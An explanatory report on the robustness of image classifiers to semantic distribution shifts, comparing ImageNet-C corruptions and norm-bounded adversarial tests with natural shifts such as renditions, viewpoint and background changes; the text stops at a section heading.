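# Robustness of image classifiers to semantic distribution shifts outside the standard benchmarks

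## What do the standard tests measure, and what is a semantic shift?

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "Norfolk terrier". Its developers show a neural network a large set of labelled pictures, adjust its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels, and then measure its accuracy on other pictures. Robustness is how well this accuracy holds up when the pictures change. Researchers usually measure it with artificial degradations such as noise, blur and fog, and with tiny pixel changes that an attacker picks to cause a mistake. Neither test covers changes such as moving a cow to a beach, laying a chair on its back or drawing a lighthouse as a cartoon. A semantic shift is a change like these, which a person could name and which does not alter the correct label.

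### ImageNet and the idea of a distribution

Most of the research uses ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs that dates from 2009. Robustness studies generally use the subset that its makers prepared for a yearly competition, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes. It has 1,000 classes, 120 of them breeds of dog, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers typed the name of each class into Flickr and other image search engines, in several languages, and paid online workers to vote on whether each result showed the object. They kept the test labels secret, so researchers normally report accuracy on the validation images (*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, 2024).

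This procedure is like drawing from a huge pool of picture-and-label pairs, some much more likely to come up than others. The pool and those likelihoods make up the training distribution. The test distribution is the corresponding pool for the images on which somebody tests or uses the classifier. For ImageNet's own validation images, the two distributions are almost the same, because the organisers gathered these images the same way as the training images. Accuracy on the validation images is called the original accuracy. When the two distributions differ, there is a distribution shift, and accuracy on the new images is called the shifted accuracy.

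*ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) checked how closely ImageNet's training and validation images match. Trained annotators compared each of the 50,000 validation images with three typical images of its class and marked which of sixteen factors, such as pose, background and lighting, differed. They did the same for 12,000 training images. The factors appeared with very similar frequencies in both sets. Accuracy on the original validation set is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier would perform if those frequencies changed.

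### Common corruptions

ImageNet-C, the best-known corruption benchmark, comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the ImageNet validation images and applied fifteen corruptions to them by algorithm, in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
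- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of every image. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a classifier handles types of damage that were not in its training data.

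The score needs some care, because fog hides an object far more than a change of brightness does and a plain average would mix easy and hard corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early neural network from 2012. Write E(s, c) for the share of images that a classifier gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) for AlexNet's share. The corruption error is

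CE(c) = (E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)) / (A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)),

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the fifteen values of CE(c). Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by construction.

For example, averaged over the five severities, AlexNet misclassified 88.6% of images under Gaussian noise and 56.5% under changed brightness. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, had corruption errors of 80% and 57% on these two corruptions, so it misclassified about 71% of the noisy images (0.80 × 88.6%) and 32% of the brightened ones (0.57 × 56.5%). If these were the only corruptions, its mCE would be (80 + 57) / 2 = 68.5%. Over all fifteen, it was 76.7%.

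An mCE can fall because a classifier has become better at clean pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compute a relative version, which subtracts each network's error on clean images from its error on corrupted ones before dividing. ResNet-50 got 23.9% of clean images wrong and AlexNet 43.5%, so the relative figure for Gaussian noise is (70.9 − 23.9) / (88.6 − 43.5), or about 104%. ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on the noisy images, but the noise raised its error rate by slightly more. These figures describe networks trained on ImageNet alone. Many current models train on huge collections from the web that already contain blurred and compressed pictures. For this reason, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) no longer consider most ImageNet-C corruptions a shift for these models in *LAION-C*.

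### Norm-bounded perturbations

The other standard test measures worst-case performance. An attacker who knows everything about the classifier adds a small change δ to an image x, and succeeds if the classifier's answer for x + δ is wrong. The size of δ, measured by a norm, can be at most ε. Under the L-infinity norm, the size is the largest change to any one colour value, and under the L2 norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

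*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard for this kind of test and gives the usual limits. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, they are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. For ImageNet the limit is 4/255 in L-infinity. Colour values in a digital picture run from 0 to 255, so an attacker on ImageNet may change every value by up to four steps, which is hard to see. The L2 limit applies to the combined size of all the changes. An attacker could change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR picture by little more than two steps each, or change a single value by half its range.

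Robust accuracy, or accuracy under attack, is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted perturbation δ. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, so testers run attacks that search for a δ that causes an error, and count the images for which they find none. Croce and colleagues run four attacks in sequence, each on the images for which the earlier ones found no error. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might find more errors.

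Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast the two standard tests as average case and worst case. For semantic shifts, it matters more that both tests start with a photograph from the test set and alter its pixel values. A dog photographed on a lawn stays on that lawn, at the same angle and in the same light. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that ImageNet-C has no occlusions, translations or rotations. Hendrycks and Dietterich did release a companion set with slight tilts and rotations, but it measures whether a classifier's answer stays the same from one frame to the next, and the frames still show the scene from the original photograph.

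### Three shifts in symbols

Statisticians sort distribution shifts by which probabilities change. Let X be the image, Y its correct label, P the probabilities in training, and Q the probabilities in the test.

- Covariate shift: P(X) ≠ Q(X), while P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X). The pictures change but the rule for labelling them does not, as when a classifier trained on daytime photographs goes to work at night.
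- Label shift: P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), while P(X | Y) = Q(X | Y). The classes become more or less common but each looks the same as before, as when a wildlife classifier moves to a region with many more foxes.
- Concept shift: P(Y | X) ≠ Q(Y | X). The same picture now deserves a different label, perhaps because zoologists have split one species into two.

Some definitions of concept shift, including the one in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), also require P(X) to stay fixed. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) explains that no amount of unlabelled images can then reveal the shift, because the distribution of images hasn't changed. By contrast, unlabelled images may be enough to reveal a shift from photographs to sketches.

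The cow on the beach is a covariate shift, but so are Gaussian noise and norm-bounded perturbations. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) also classes adversarial examples and changes of style as covariate shifts. Requiring that the label stay the same does not separate semantic shifts from the rest. *DC4L* (Lin, Jang and colleagues, 2023) defines a "semantic preserving" transform as one after which a perfect classifier would give the same answer as before, and it counts common corruptions among such transforms. Semantic shifts must therefore differ from other covariate shifts in the kind of change, which the notation for covariate shift does not record.

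### Two meanings of "semantic shift"

The term "semantic shift" is confusing because a neighbouring field uses it for nearly the opposite situation. Researchers who build detectors for unfamiliar inputs use it to mean that new classes appear. *The Semantic Shift Benchmark* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses the term this way. It tests models trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes with objects from other classes in the larger database, and grades those classes as easy or hard by how closely they resemble the known ones. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) still uses the term in this sense.

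Even within this usage, the formal definitions differ. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines a semantic shift as a change in P(Y), and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it as a change in P(Y | X). Li and colleagues use the term to cover both concept drift and label shift.

The two kinds of shift differ in what the classifier should do. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system that encounters a bicycle but has never learned that category. It should flag the object as unknown. If a classifier that has learned the category sees a bicycle hanging from a ceiling, it should still answer "bicycle". In this report, only the second case is a semantic shift, because the content of the picture changes in a way a person could name but the correct label stays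 the same. Detection researchers would call this a covariate shift, so a paper's reported success on "semantic shift" may not apply to it.

The same photograph can be a semantic shift or a new class, depending on the list of labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich trained classifiers to recognise 25 broad types, such as "bird", and then tested them on subtypes absent from training. An unfamiliar species of bird is a semantic shift in the sense used here if the label is "bird", but a new class if the labels are species.

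### Hard cases

Snow in an image can be a common corruption or a semantic shift, and a person could recognize it in either case. ImageNet-C uses software to add flakes to a finished photograph, so the lawn underneath stays green. This is a common corruption because it degrades the image without changing the scene. Real snowfall causes a semantic shift by changing the scene itself. The ground is white, the light is flat and the dog may be up to its chest in a drift.

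Software can change the scene in an image as well as corrupt the image. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) use an image generator to produce snow that ranges from a light fall to a covering that buries objects, and the heavier snow changes the scene itself. They also compared their weather images with real ones from OOD-CV, a collection of photographs sorted by the type of shift. A ResNet-50 classifier stayed near 95% accuracy on mild generated weather and became less accurate as the weather grew heavier, but it still did better than on the real photographs. They attribute this gap to the real photographs also differing in size, quality and noise. If they are right, accuracy on photographs taken in snow rarely measures the effect of snow alone.

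A plush toy of a dog is a harder case, because it is not obvious that the label still applies. ImageNet's annotators were told to collect only photographs and to leave out paintings and drawings. ImageNet-R was built from the kinds of image those instructions excluded, and contains 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) lists the search terms used to find them, which include "plush objects", "toys" and "origami", and counts each picture as an example of the class it depicts. Dünkel and colleagues likewise treat plush-toy style as a change that keeps the label. That seems reasonable as long as "dog" means "depicts a dog", but for a pet-door camera it means a real dog, so the toy belongs to another class.

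The broad reading leaves two complications. First, a toy may keep the label "dog" but lose the label "Norfolk terrier". *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) uses only 200 classes partly because annotators would struggle to tell renditions of Norfolk terriers from Norwich terriers. Second, a strong change of style can make another label plausible. Dünkel and colleagues saw classifiers fail abruptly at a certain strength of cartoon style, and suggest that the classifiers may have switched to answering "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet class. It is debatable whether that answer is a mistake.

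A semantic shift is a difference between two collections of images, not a property of a single image. For example, an object half hidden behind a fence keeps its label as long as a person could still tell what it is. But ImageNet already includes partly hidden objects, because Russakovsky and colleagues encouraged their workers to accept images regardless of occlusion. There is a shift only if the test images hide more of the object than the training images did, or hide it differently. The same reasoning applies to other kinds of variation, such as pose and background. Idrissi and colleagues found that around 80% of validation images differed from the typical images of their class in pose, and about as many in background. Li and colleagues use software to paste shapes or stickers over the object, which is an artificial degradation and therefore counts as a corruption.

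### Three shift families

Semantic shifts fall into three families according to what changes. The table sorts the sixteen ImageNet-X factors among them.

| Shift family | Example | ImageNet-X factors |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | A cow standing in the sea at a beach | Background; other objects present |
| Viewing conditions | A kitchen chair on its back, seen from above at dusk | Pose; partial view; blocked by an object; blocked by a person; smaller; larger; brighter; darker |
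| Look of the object itself | A lighthouse drawn as a cartoon | Colour; shape; texture; pattern; style; subcategory |

Some of the placements are a matter of judgement, because colour depends on the light as well as the object, and whatever blocks the view is also part of the surroundings. There is some evidence that the list of factors is fairly complete. When Idrissi and colleagues let annotators describe the main difference in one word of their own, the twenty most frequent answers all fitted one of the sixteen factors.

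Real photographs seldom involve only one family of shift. The cow photograph comes from the sample form published by Idrissi and colleagues, and its annotator ticked six factors: pose, partial view, blocked by an object, small in the frame, background and colour. If a classifier got this picture wrong, the cause might be the sea in the background, or it might be that the cow is small and partly hidden.

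## Do good scores on the standard tests carry over to semantic shifts?

Good scores on the standard tests mostly do not carry over, although it depends on the shift. The main evidence comes from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test settings. It found that robustness to corruptions and norm-bounded perturbations was at best a weak guide to robustness on unaltered photographs. Other researchers have found cases where good corruption scores do carry over, mainly to real camera blur and to drawings and paintings.

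### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori and colleagues call a shift synthetic if the test images are altered copies of existing ones, and natural if they are unmodified. Natural shifts therefore include both semantic shifts in real photographs and hard-to-describe differences between two photo collections.

Better classifiers tend to do better on every test, so a training method can appear to add robustness when it has only raised accuracy overall. Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two classifiers. The first has 80% accuracy on the original data and 75% on the shifted data, while the second falls from 90% to 76%. The second is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy dropped by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

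To judge how large a loss is normal, they plotted shifted accuracy against original accuracy for 78 ordinary classifiers, meaning networks trained on ImageNet without any special method for robustness. They rescaled each accuracy x to ln(x / (1 − x)), which spreads out values close to 0% and 100%, and fitted a straight line. (Researchers call the tendency of classifiers to fall near such a line "accuracy on the line".) Converted back to percentages, the line gives β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary classifier whose original accuracy is x. If acc1(f) is the original accuracy of a classifier f and acc2(f) its shifted accuracy, its effective robustness is

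ρ(f) = acc2(f) − β(acc1(f)).

Suppose ordinary classifiers with 80% accuracy on the original images reach 68% on the shifted images, and those with 90% reach 80%. A classifier that scores 80% on the original images and 75% on the shifted ones then has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = 7 points, while one that scores 90% and 76% has an effective robustness of 76 − 80 = −4 points.

A method can raise effective robustness and still be useless, because it may lower both accuracies and merely lower the original accuracy more. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness. If f′ is the classifier f after someone has applied the method to it, then

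τ(f′) = acc2(f′) − acc2(f).

Suppose the 80% classifier came from applying a special training method to a network that had scored 78% on the shifted images. Its relative robustness is 75 − 78 = −3 points, so the method lowered accuracy on the images it was supposed to help with. A useful method needs to score above zero on both measures. These measures are for judging training methods, though, and someone choosing between the two finished classifiers for the shifted images should still take the one that gets 76%.

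### Corruption scores and unmodified photographs

Taori and colleagues compared synthetic tests, including 38 corruptions and several norm-bounded attacks, with seven natural test sets of unmodified images. They focused mostly on ImageNetV2, a later test set built by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. After excluding ordinary classifiers, they computed each remaining network's effective robustness on the synthetic tests and on ImageNetV2. The correlation between the two was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for norm-bounded attacks. Corruption robustness therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24² ≈ 0.06).

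ImageNetV2 is not an ideal test for semantic shifts, because it is hard to say how it differs from ImageNet. Classifiers also showed very little effective robustness on it, so there was little to predict. The line fits the ordinary classifiers almost perfectly, and among networks more accurate than a ResNet-50, the largest listed gain was 2.1 points above it. But Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they repeated the comparison on their other natural tests, including ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied scenes and positions.

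They also checked whether averaging over many corruptions hid a few good predictors. No single synthetic test consistently predicted robustness to the natural shifts. Brightness and Gaussian blur did better than most on test sets such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but networks trained on brightened or blurred pictures gained no substantial effective robustness there. A corruption can thus be a fair indicator of robustness without being useful for training. Only training on larger and more varied image collections helped on several natural shifts, and developers have since used much larger and more varied ones.

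*The Many Faces of Robustness* disputes part of this. ImageNet-C only simulates noise, blur and fog, so Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compared it with real blur. They searched Flickr for the names of ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes, which they call Real Blurry Images. They then tried four ways of improving a classifier: making it larger, adding self-attention (layers that relate distant parts of a picture to one another), training first on a larger dataset, and training on altered copies of the images. All four improved results on both ImageNet-C and the real blurry photographs.

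This is good evidence that simulated blur can stand in for real blur, but it says much less about semantic shifts.

The results on ImageNet-R, the collection of drawings, toys and other renditions, bear more directly on semantic shifts. The new training method, DeepAugment, passes each training photograph through a network built for compressing or enlarging images, after randomly disturbing that network's internals, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their sign. The classifier trains on the distorted but still recognisable picture alongside the clean one. DeepAugment was combined with AugMix, an earlier method that mixes simple operations such as shifting a picture or reducing its number of colour levels. Neither method uses the ImageNet-C corruptions.

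Using the two methods together reduced a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%. Its error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes was almost unchanged, going from 7.9% to 8.0%, so higher accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't explain the improvement. Taori and colleagues also found a substantial gain from the same combination, an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. Both groups thus found that training aimed at corruptions can help with at least one kind of semantic shift, the change from photographs to other styles.

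The papers also mostly agree that gains on the standard tests don't carry over to every shift. *The Many Faces of Robustness* includes a test with shopfronts from Google StreetView. The classifiers learned to recognize 20 types of business from pictures taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada. On pictures from France, a ResNet-50's error rose from 27.2% to 56.7%. AugMix lowered the French figure only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment alone raised it to 59.1%. A change of year or camera had little effect on any of the networks.

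Another test used pictures of clothing and varied the size of the garment in the frame, how much of it was hidden, the viewpoint and the zoom. The score (mean average precision, where higher is better) fell from 77.6 on familiar conditions to an average of 55.1 on the altered ones. The best of the other methods reached 58.3, and most of the gains were no larger than expected from the networks' higher scores on familiar conditions. In these tests, the methods that do well on ImageNet-C helped with artistic style but not with viewing conditions or the look of shops in another country. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that training on altered copies helped on ImageNet-C, real blur and ImageNet-R, but not on clothing or shopfronts.

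### Why gains on corruptions spread unevenly

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports that data augmentation (adding altered copies of pictures to the training set) is still a dominant way to improve corruption scores. To keep the test fair, researchers usually leave the benchmark's own corruptions out of the training set. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) showed that this precaution is not enough.

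Their first experiment concerns motion blur. They trained several classifiers on CIFAR-10, none of them on blurred pictures. Classifiers trained on pictures made by overlaying shifted or rotated copies did much better on motion blur than a classifier trained on clean pictures. Training on colour changes didn't help. The overlays probably helped because several slightly shifted copies of a picture look blurred when combined.

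To measure such likeness in general, Mintun and colleagues used the internal features that a trained network computes from a picture, written f̂(x) for a picture x. For any alteration t, they averaged the change in these features over a sample of pictures:

f(t) = average of [f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)].

Two alterations are alike if they move the features in a similar direction and by a similar amount. A training method produces alterations at random, so the researchers drew 100,000 of them and measured the distance from the corruption's average effect to the closest one. They call this the minimal sample distance.

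They used the closest alteration rather than the average one because a few similar training examples are apparently enough to keep the error low. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained impulse noise.

They then built 512 training schemes out of nine basic operations and compared each scheme's distance from a corruption with the resulting classifier's error on that corruption. The rank correlation between the two was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C. Brightness was one of the three exceptions.

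If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions, kept ten that were far from ImageNet-C by their measure, and set the severities so that the new set would be about as hard as the old one for an ordinary ResNet-50. They fixed the selection procedure before looking at how the training methods performed. The table gives error rates in per cent and the improvement over ordinary training, calculated from those rates.

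| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Improvement on ImageNet-C | Improvement on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training pictures. It scores as well as AugMix on ImageNet-C, but almost all of its advantage disappears on the new corruptions. AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of ordinary image edits, has a small advantage and keeps most of it. DeepAugment with AugMix loses nearly half of its improvement but still scores well above the rest, so its improvement seems to come partly from something more general than resemblance to the benchmark, although its network was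 obtained already trained, with somewhat different settings. Five other networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, so it is unlikely that the new corruptions are simply harder.

Mintun and colleagues suggest that similarity could also explain why Taori and colleagues and *The Many Faces of Robustness* disagree. Simulated corruptions would predict performance on real ones that resemble them, and the two studies used different sets of both. Mintun and colleagues didn't test this on real images. Applying the idea to semantic shifts also extends it beyond its original purpose, because they designed their measure for alterations that leave a picture's content unchanged. Still, it fits the result for French shopfronts, since adding noise, blur or recolouring to a picture of an American pharmacy doesn't make it resemble a French one.

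### Training against norm-bounded attacks

Adversarial training is the usual way to do well on the norm-bounded test. At each step, an attack alters the training pictures to cause mistakes, and the network learns from the altered pictures. Taori and colleagues found one natural shift for which this gave clear effective robustness. It appears in two of their test sets, which consist of short video clips. The original accuracy is measured on one chosen frame from each clip, and the shifted accuracy on whichever nearby frame the classifier does worst on. The frames look nearly the same to a person.

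Networks trained against norm-bounded attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But their relative robustness was negative, averaging −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust for ResNet-50 networks. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarial training made predictions steadier from frame to frame, but it lowered accuracy so much that networks trained without it still did better on the hardest frames. This exception is narrow, because neighbouring video frames differ by small changes, much as attacked pictures differ from their originals.

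Adversarial training has had mixed results on ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues report one adversarially trained network with an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7, so it was more accurate there than its counterpart without adversarial training. *The Many Faces of Robustness* tested a network trained against L-infinity attacks by a different recipe. Its error was 68.6% on ImageNet-R and 25.1% on ordinary photographs of the same classes, against 63.9% and 7.9% for a standard ResNet-50. Adversarial training can evidently help with renditions, but the benefit depends on the network and the recipe.

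Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, asked how well such training holds up against attacks of a different type. They trained 48 networks against eight attacks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, uses six attacks that a developer is not supposed to train on:

- a perturbation limited by the L1 norm, which is the sum of all the changes
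- an elastic warp
- changes to the frequencies in which a JPEG file stores a picture
- fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise, each with settings that the attacker tunes to cause errors

Attacks differ in strength, so the score compares each network with specialists. For an attack A, Kang and colleagues add up the network's accuracy at six attack sizes and divide by the corresponding sum for the best networks trained against A itself:

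score(A) = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies) / (sum of the specialists' accuracies).

A score of 100 means the network does as well as the specialists. The unforeseen-attack score is the average over the six attacks. The table gives the results for increasing sizes of the L-infinity attack used in training, measured in steps on the 0-to-255 colour scale.

| Attack size in training | Accuracy on clean images (%) | L-infinity score | Unforeseen-attack score |
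|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Both scores rise up to a size of 4. Over the next two rows, the L-infinity score keeps rising, while the unforeseen-attack score levels off and then drops by about ten points. A developer who looked only at the L-infinity score would choose the network trained at size 16, which does worse than the one trained at size 4 on both unforeseen attacks and clean pictures.

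In the table, adversarial training still helps against other attacks, as even the worst adversarially trained network scores more than twice as high as the network trained without it. The decline starts only above 4/255, the usual limit for ImageNet on the RobustBench leaderboard. Training against L2 attacks worked better, with a best unforeseen-attack score of 50.7, and training against both norms together raised this only to 50.9. These results come from the 2019 version of ImageNet-UA, which its developers later enlarged.

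A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and without any attacks scored only 6.1 against L-infinity attacks. But its unforeseen-attack score was 23.2, compared with 13.2 for the same network without AugMix. The norm-bounded test would show almost none of this improvement.

People who want to get a banned picture past an automatic filter can make large changes to it, such as pasting patterns over it or tilting it inside another picture, as long as viewers can still make out the content. In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023), Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues built 22 such alterations and reserved three for testing. They grouped 207 of the ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as "dog", because strong alterations make breeds hard for people to tell apart. They checked 50 examples of each alteration by eye and allowed at most two that a person could not classify.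 A network gets credit for a picture only if it answers correctly under all three reserved alterations.

Adversarial training with an L-infinity limit of 4/255 lowered accuracy on the held-out alterations, whether the network otherwise trained only on clean images or also on the other 19 alterations. AugMix helped substantially with a low-contrast pattern of triangles but not at all with an alteration that combines a perspective change with a second photograph. Training on the 19 alterations improved accuracy on eight other versions of ImageNet, but the improvements were fairly small, and the largest was on ImageNet-C, whose corruptions most resemble the alterations. This is roughly what Mintun and colleagues would predict.

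Norm-bounded tests don't cover even small movements of the picture. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels gives nearly every pixel the value of a nearby one, which can be a very large change along an edge. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width and height. They tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts on each picture, and counted the picture as correct only if the classifier was right every time. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet fell from 76% to 31%. With a single random rotation and shift per picture, its accuracy was 63%.

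On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 93% to 3% under the worst combination of rotation and shift, and that of a network trained against L-infinity attacks fell from 80% to 6%. On handwritten digits, the network trained against attacks did far worse than the ordinary one, with 1% accuracy compared with 26%. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that robustness to small pixel changes and robustness to rotations and shifts are largely independent. They improved the ImageNet result with two methods that use rotations and shifts directly. Training on the worst of ten randomly rotated and shifted versions of each picture raised worst-case accuracy from 31% to 53%. Taking a majority vote over the network's answers to several randomly rotated and shifted copies of the test picture raised it from 31% to 40% without any change in training. The two methods together reached 56%.

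Larger training sets had not removed this weakness by 2024. *Lost in Translation* (2024) tested OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two models trained at very large scale, on images shifted by as little as one pixel. Fewer than 63% of the answers from DINOv2, the most accurate model in the comparison, stayed the same under the worst one-pixel shift.

*Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an attack that comes closer to a semantic shift. It separates a picture into hue, saturation and brightness, then shifts the hue of every pixel by one amount and the saturation by another, searching for amounts that change the classifier's answer. Brightness stays fixed, which preserves the outlines and shading, so the result looks like the same object in a different colour. However, the pixel values may differ from the original's by far more than any norm limit allows.

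These tests all alter an existing photograph, and most of them are not semantic shifts in the sense used here, so they are only indirectly relevant. Robustness to one small family of pixel changes often does not extend to tilted, recoloured or partly covered copies of the same photograph, which gives little reason to expect it to extend to photographs of different scenes.

### Choosing corruptions that predict more

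A corruption benchmark might better predict robustness to natural shifts if it used different corruptions. ImageNet-C, for instance, includes three types of noise and four of blur but no rotation. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, looked for a principled way to choose the corruptions.

They started with 40 corruptions and measured how far each pair overlaps by training one network on each corruption and checking how much that helped with the other. Suppose training on blur improves performance on noise 60% as much as training on noise does, and training on noise improves performance on blur 40% as much as training on blur does. The overlap is the average of the two, 0.5. (Negative averages are set to zero.) They then grouped corruptions with similar patterns of overlap, which produced six categories. Five are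 recognisable to a person: spatial changes, blurs, changes of lighting, fine-grained artefacts such as noise, and colour distortions. The sixth is a mixture of corruptions with no obvious common feature.

In a test on 21 networks that were not used to form the categories, the accuracy losses under two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when the corruptions came from the same category, and only 0.10 when they came from different categories. Adding a fourth kind of blur to a benchmark therefore provides little new information.

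Laugros and colleagues then generated thousands of small benchmarks at random and compared them with five natural test sets: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A (photographs selected because a ResNet-50 had got them wrong), ImageNet-R and a set of sketches. Benchmarks with six corruptions from only two categories had an average correlation of 0.668 with the natural tests, while those with one corruption from each of the six categories reached 0.716. Benchmarks with three from each category reached 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C. Their advantage over ImageNet-C was largest on ImageNet-R (0.707 against 0.565). On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-C had the higher correlation (0.857 against 0.785), and the researchers have no explanation for this.

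These correlations seem to conflict with the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found between corruptions and ImageNetV2, most likely because the two groups measured different things. Laugros and colleagues used the drop in accuracy from the original test to the shifted one, without subtracting the drop that a network's original accuracy would predict. More accurate networks tend to lose less on many tests, which produces a correlation even if no training method's benefit carries over from one test to another. Laugros and colleagues say they checked that original accuracies were comparable, but their networks range from a small ResNet-18 to a much larger ResNeXt-101 pretrained on a huge image collection. A varied set of corruptions is probably a better benchmark than a lopsided one, but it is unclear how much it would add once original accuracy is taken into account.

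### Predicting which pictures will fail

Classifiers' responses to corruptions can be used to pick out individual pictures, as well as to score a classifier as a whole. Wei, Zhang and colleagues tried this in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (September 2026). They used existing collections of ImageNet pictures that researchers had rephotographed from a screen or a print. Rephotographing adds the effects of real cameras and lighting but leaves the scene unchanged, so it is closer to a common corruption than to a semantic shift. They tested 44 classifiers, including many recent web-scale models.

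Wei and colleagues took the pictures that a classifier labelled correctly in clean form, applied nine corruptions to each at two severities, and averaged the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. They treated pictures with a low average as risky. Under the milder recapture conditions, the riskiest 20% of the pictures contained 67% of the failures on screens and 45% of those on prints, whereas a random 20% would contain about 20%. Ranking the pictures by the classifier's confidence in its answer to the clean version, which requires no extra computation, gave 58% and 36%. Using eighteen mild geometric and brightness changes instead gave 60% and 37%. The corruptions therefore predicted failures better than either alternative, but by less than ten percentage points.

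The risk scores contain information about the particular picture, beyond its class. When the researchers swapped the scores among pictures of the same class, the ranking became little better than chance. The probability that a picture that fails ranks as riskier than one that survives (0.5 for guessing) fell from about 0.85 to 0.55 on screens and from about 0.80 to 0.58 on prints.

Corruption results also helped predict the accuracy of whole classifiers. Predictions based only on accuracy on clean pictures were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points for mild recapture on screens and 6.6 for mild recapture on prints. Adding the results on corrupted pictures reduced these errors to 2.7 and 3.0. This result is more favourable than the one from 2020, and the type of shift may well be the reason, since a recaptured print has much the same faults that the corruptions imitate. But under the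 most extreme print conditions, where the classifiers were right less than 20% of the time on average, the ranking of individual pictures scored 0.51, which is no better than guessing.

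## Why can a classifier pass the standard tests and still fail?

The standard tests leave the scene in a photograph unchanged, so they do not show which parts of the scene a classifier depends on. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why classifiers that pass these tests still fail, and more than one can apply to the same classifier. A picture of a new scene lies far outside the range that norm-bounded tests cover. The classifier may also use a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general, such as grass for cows. The best-known proposed shortcut is surface texture, although researchers disagree about how much it explains. Or the training data may have contained nothing like the new picture.

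### Distance

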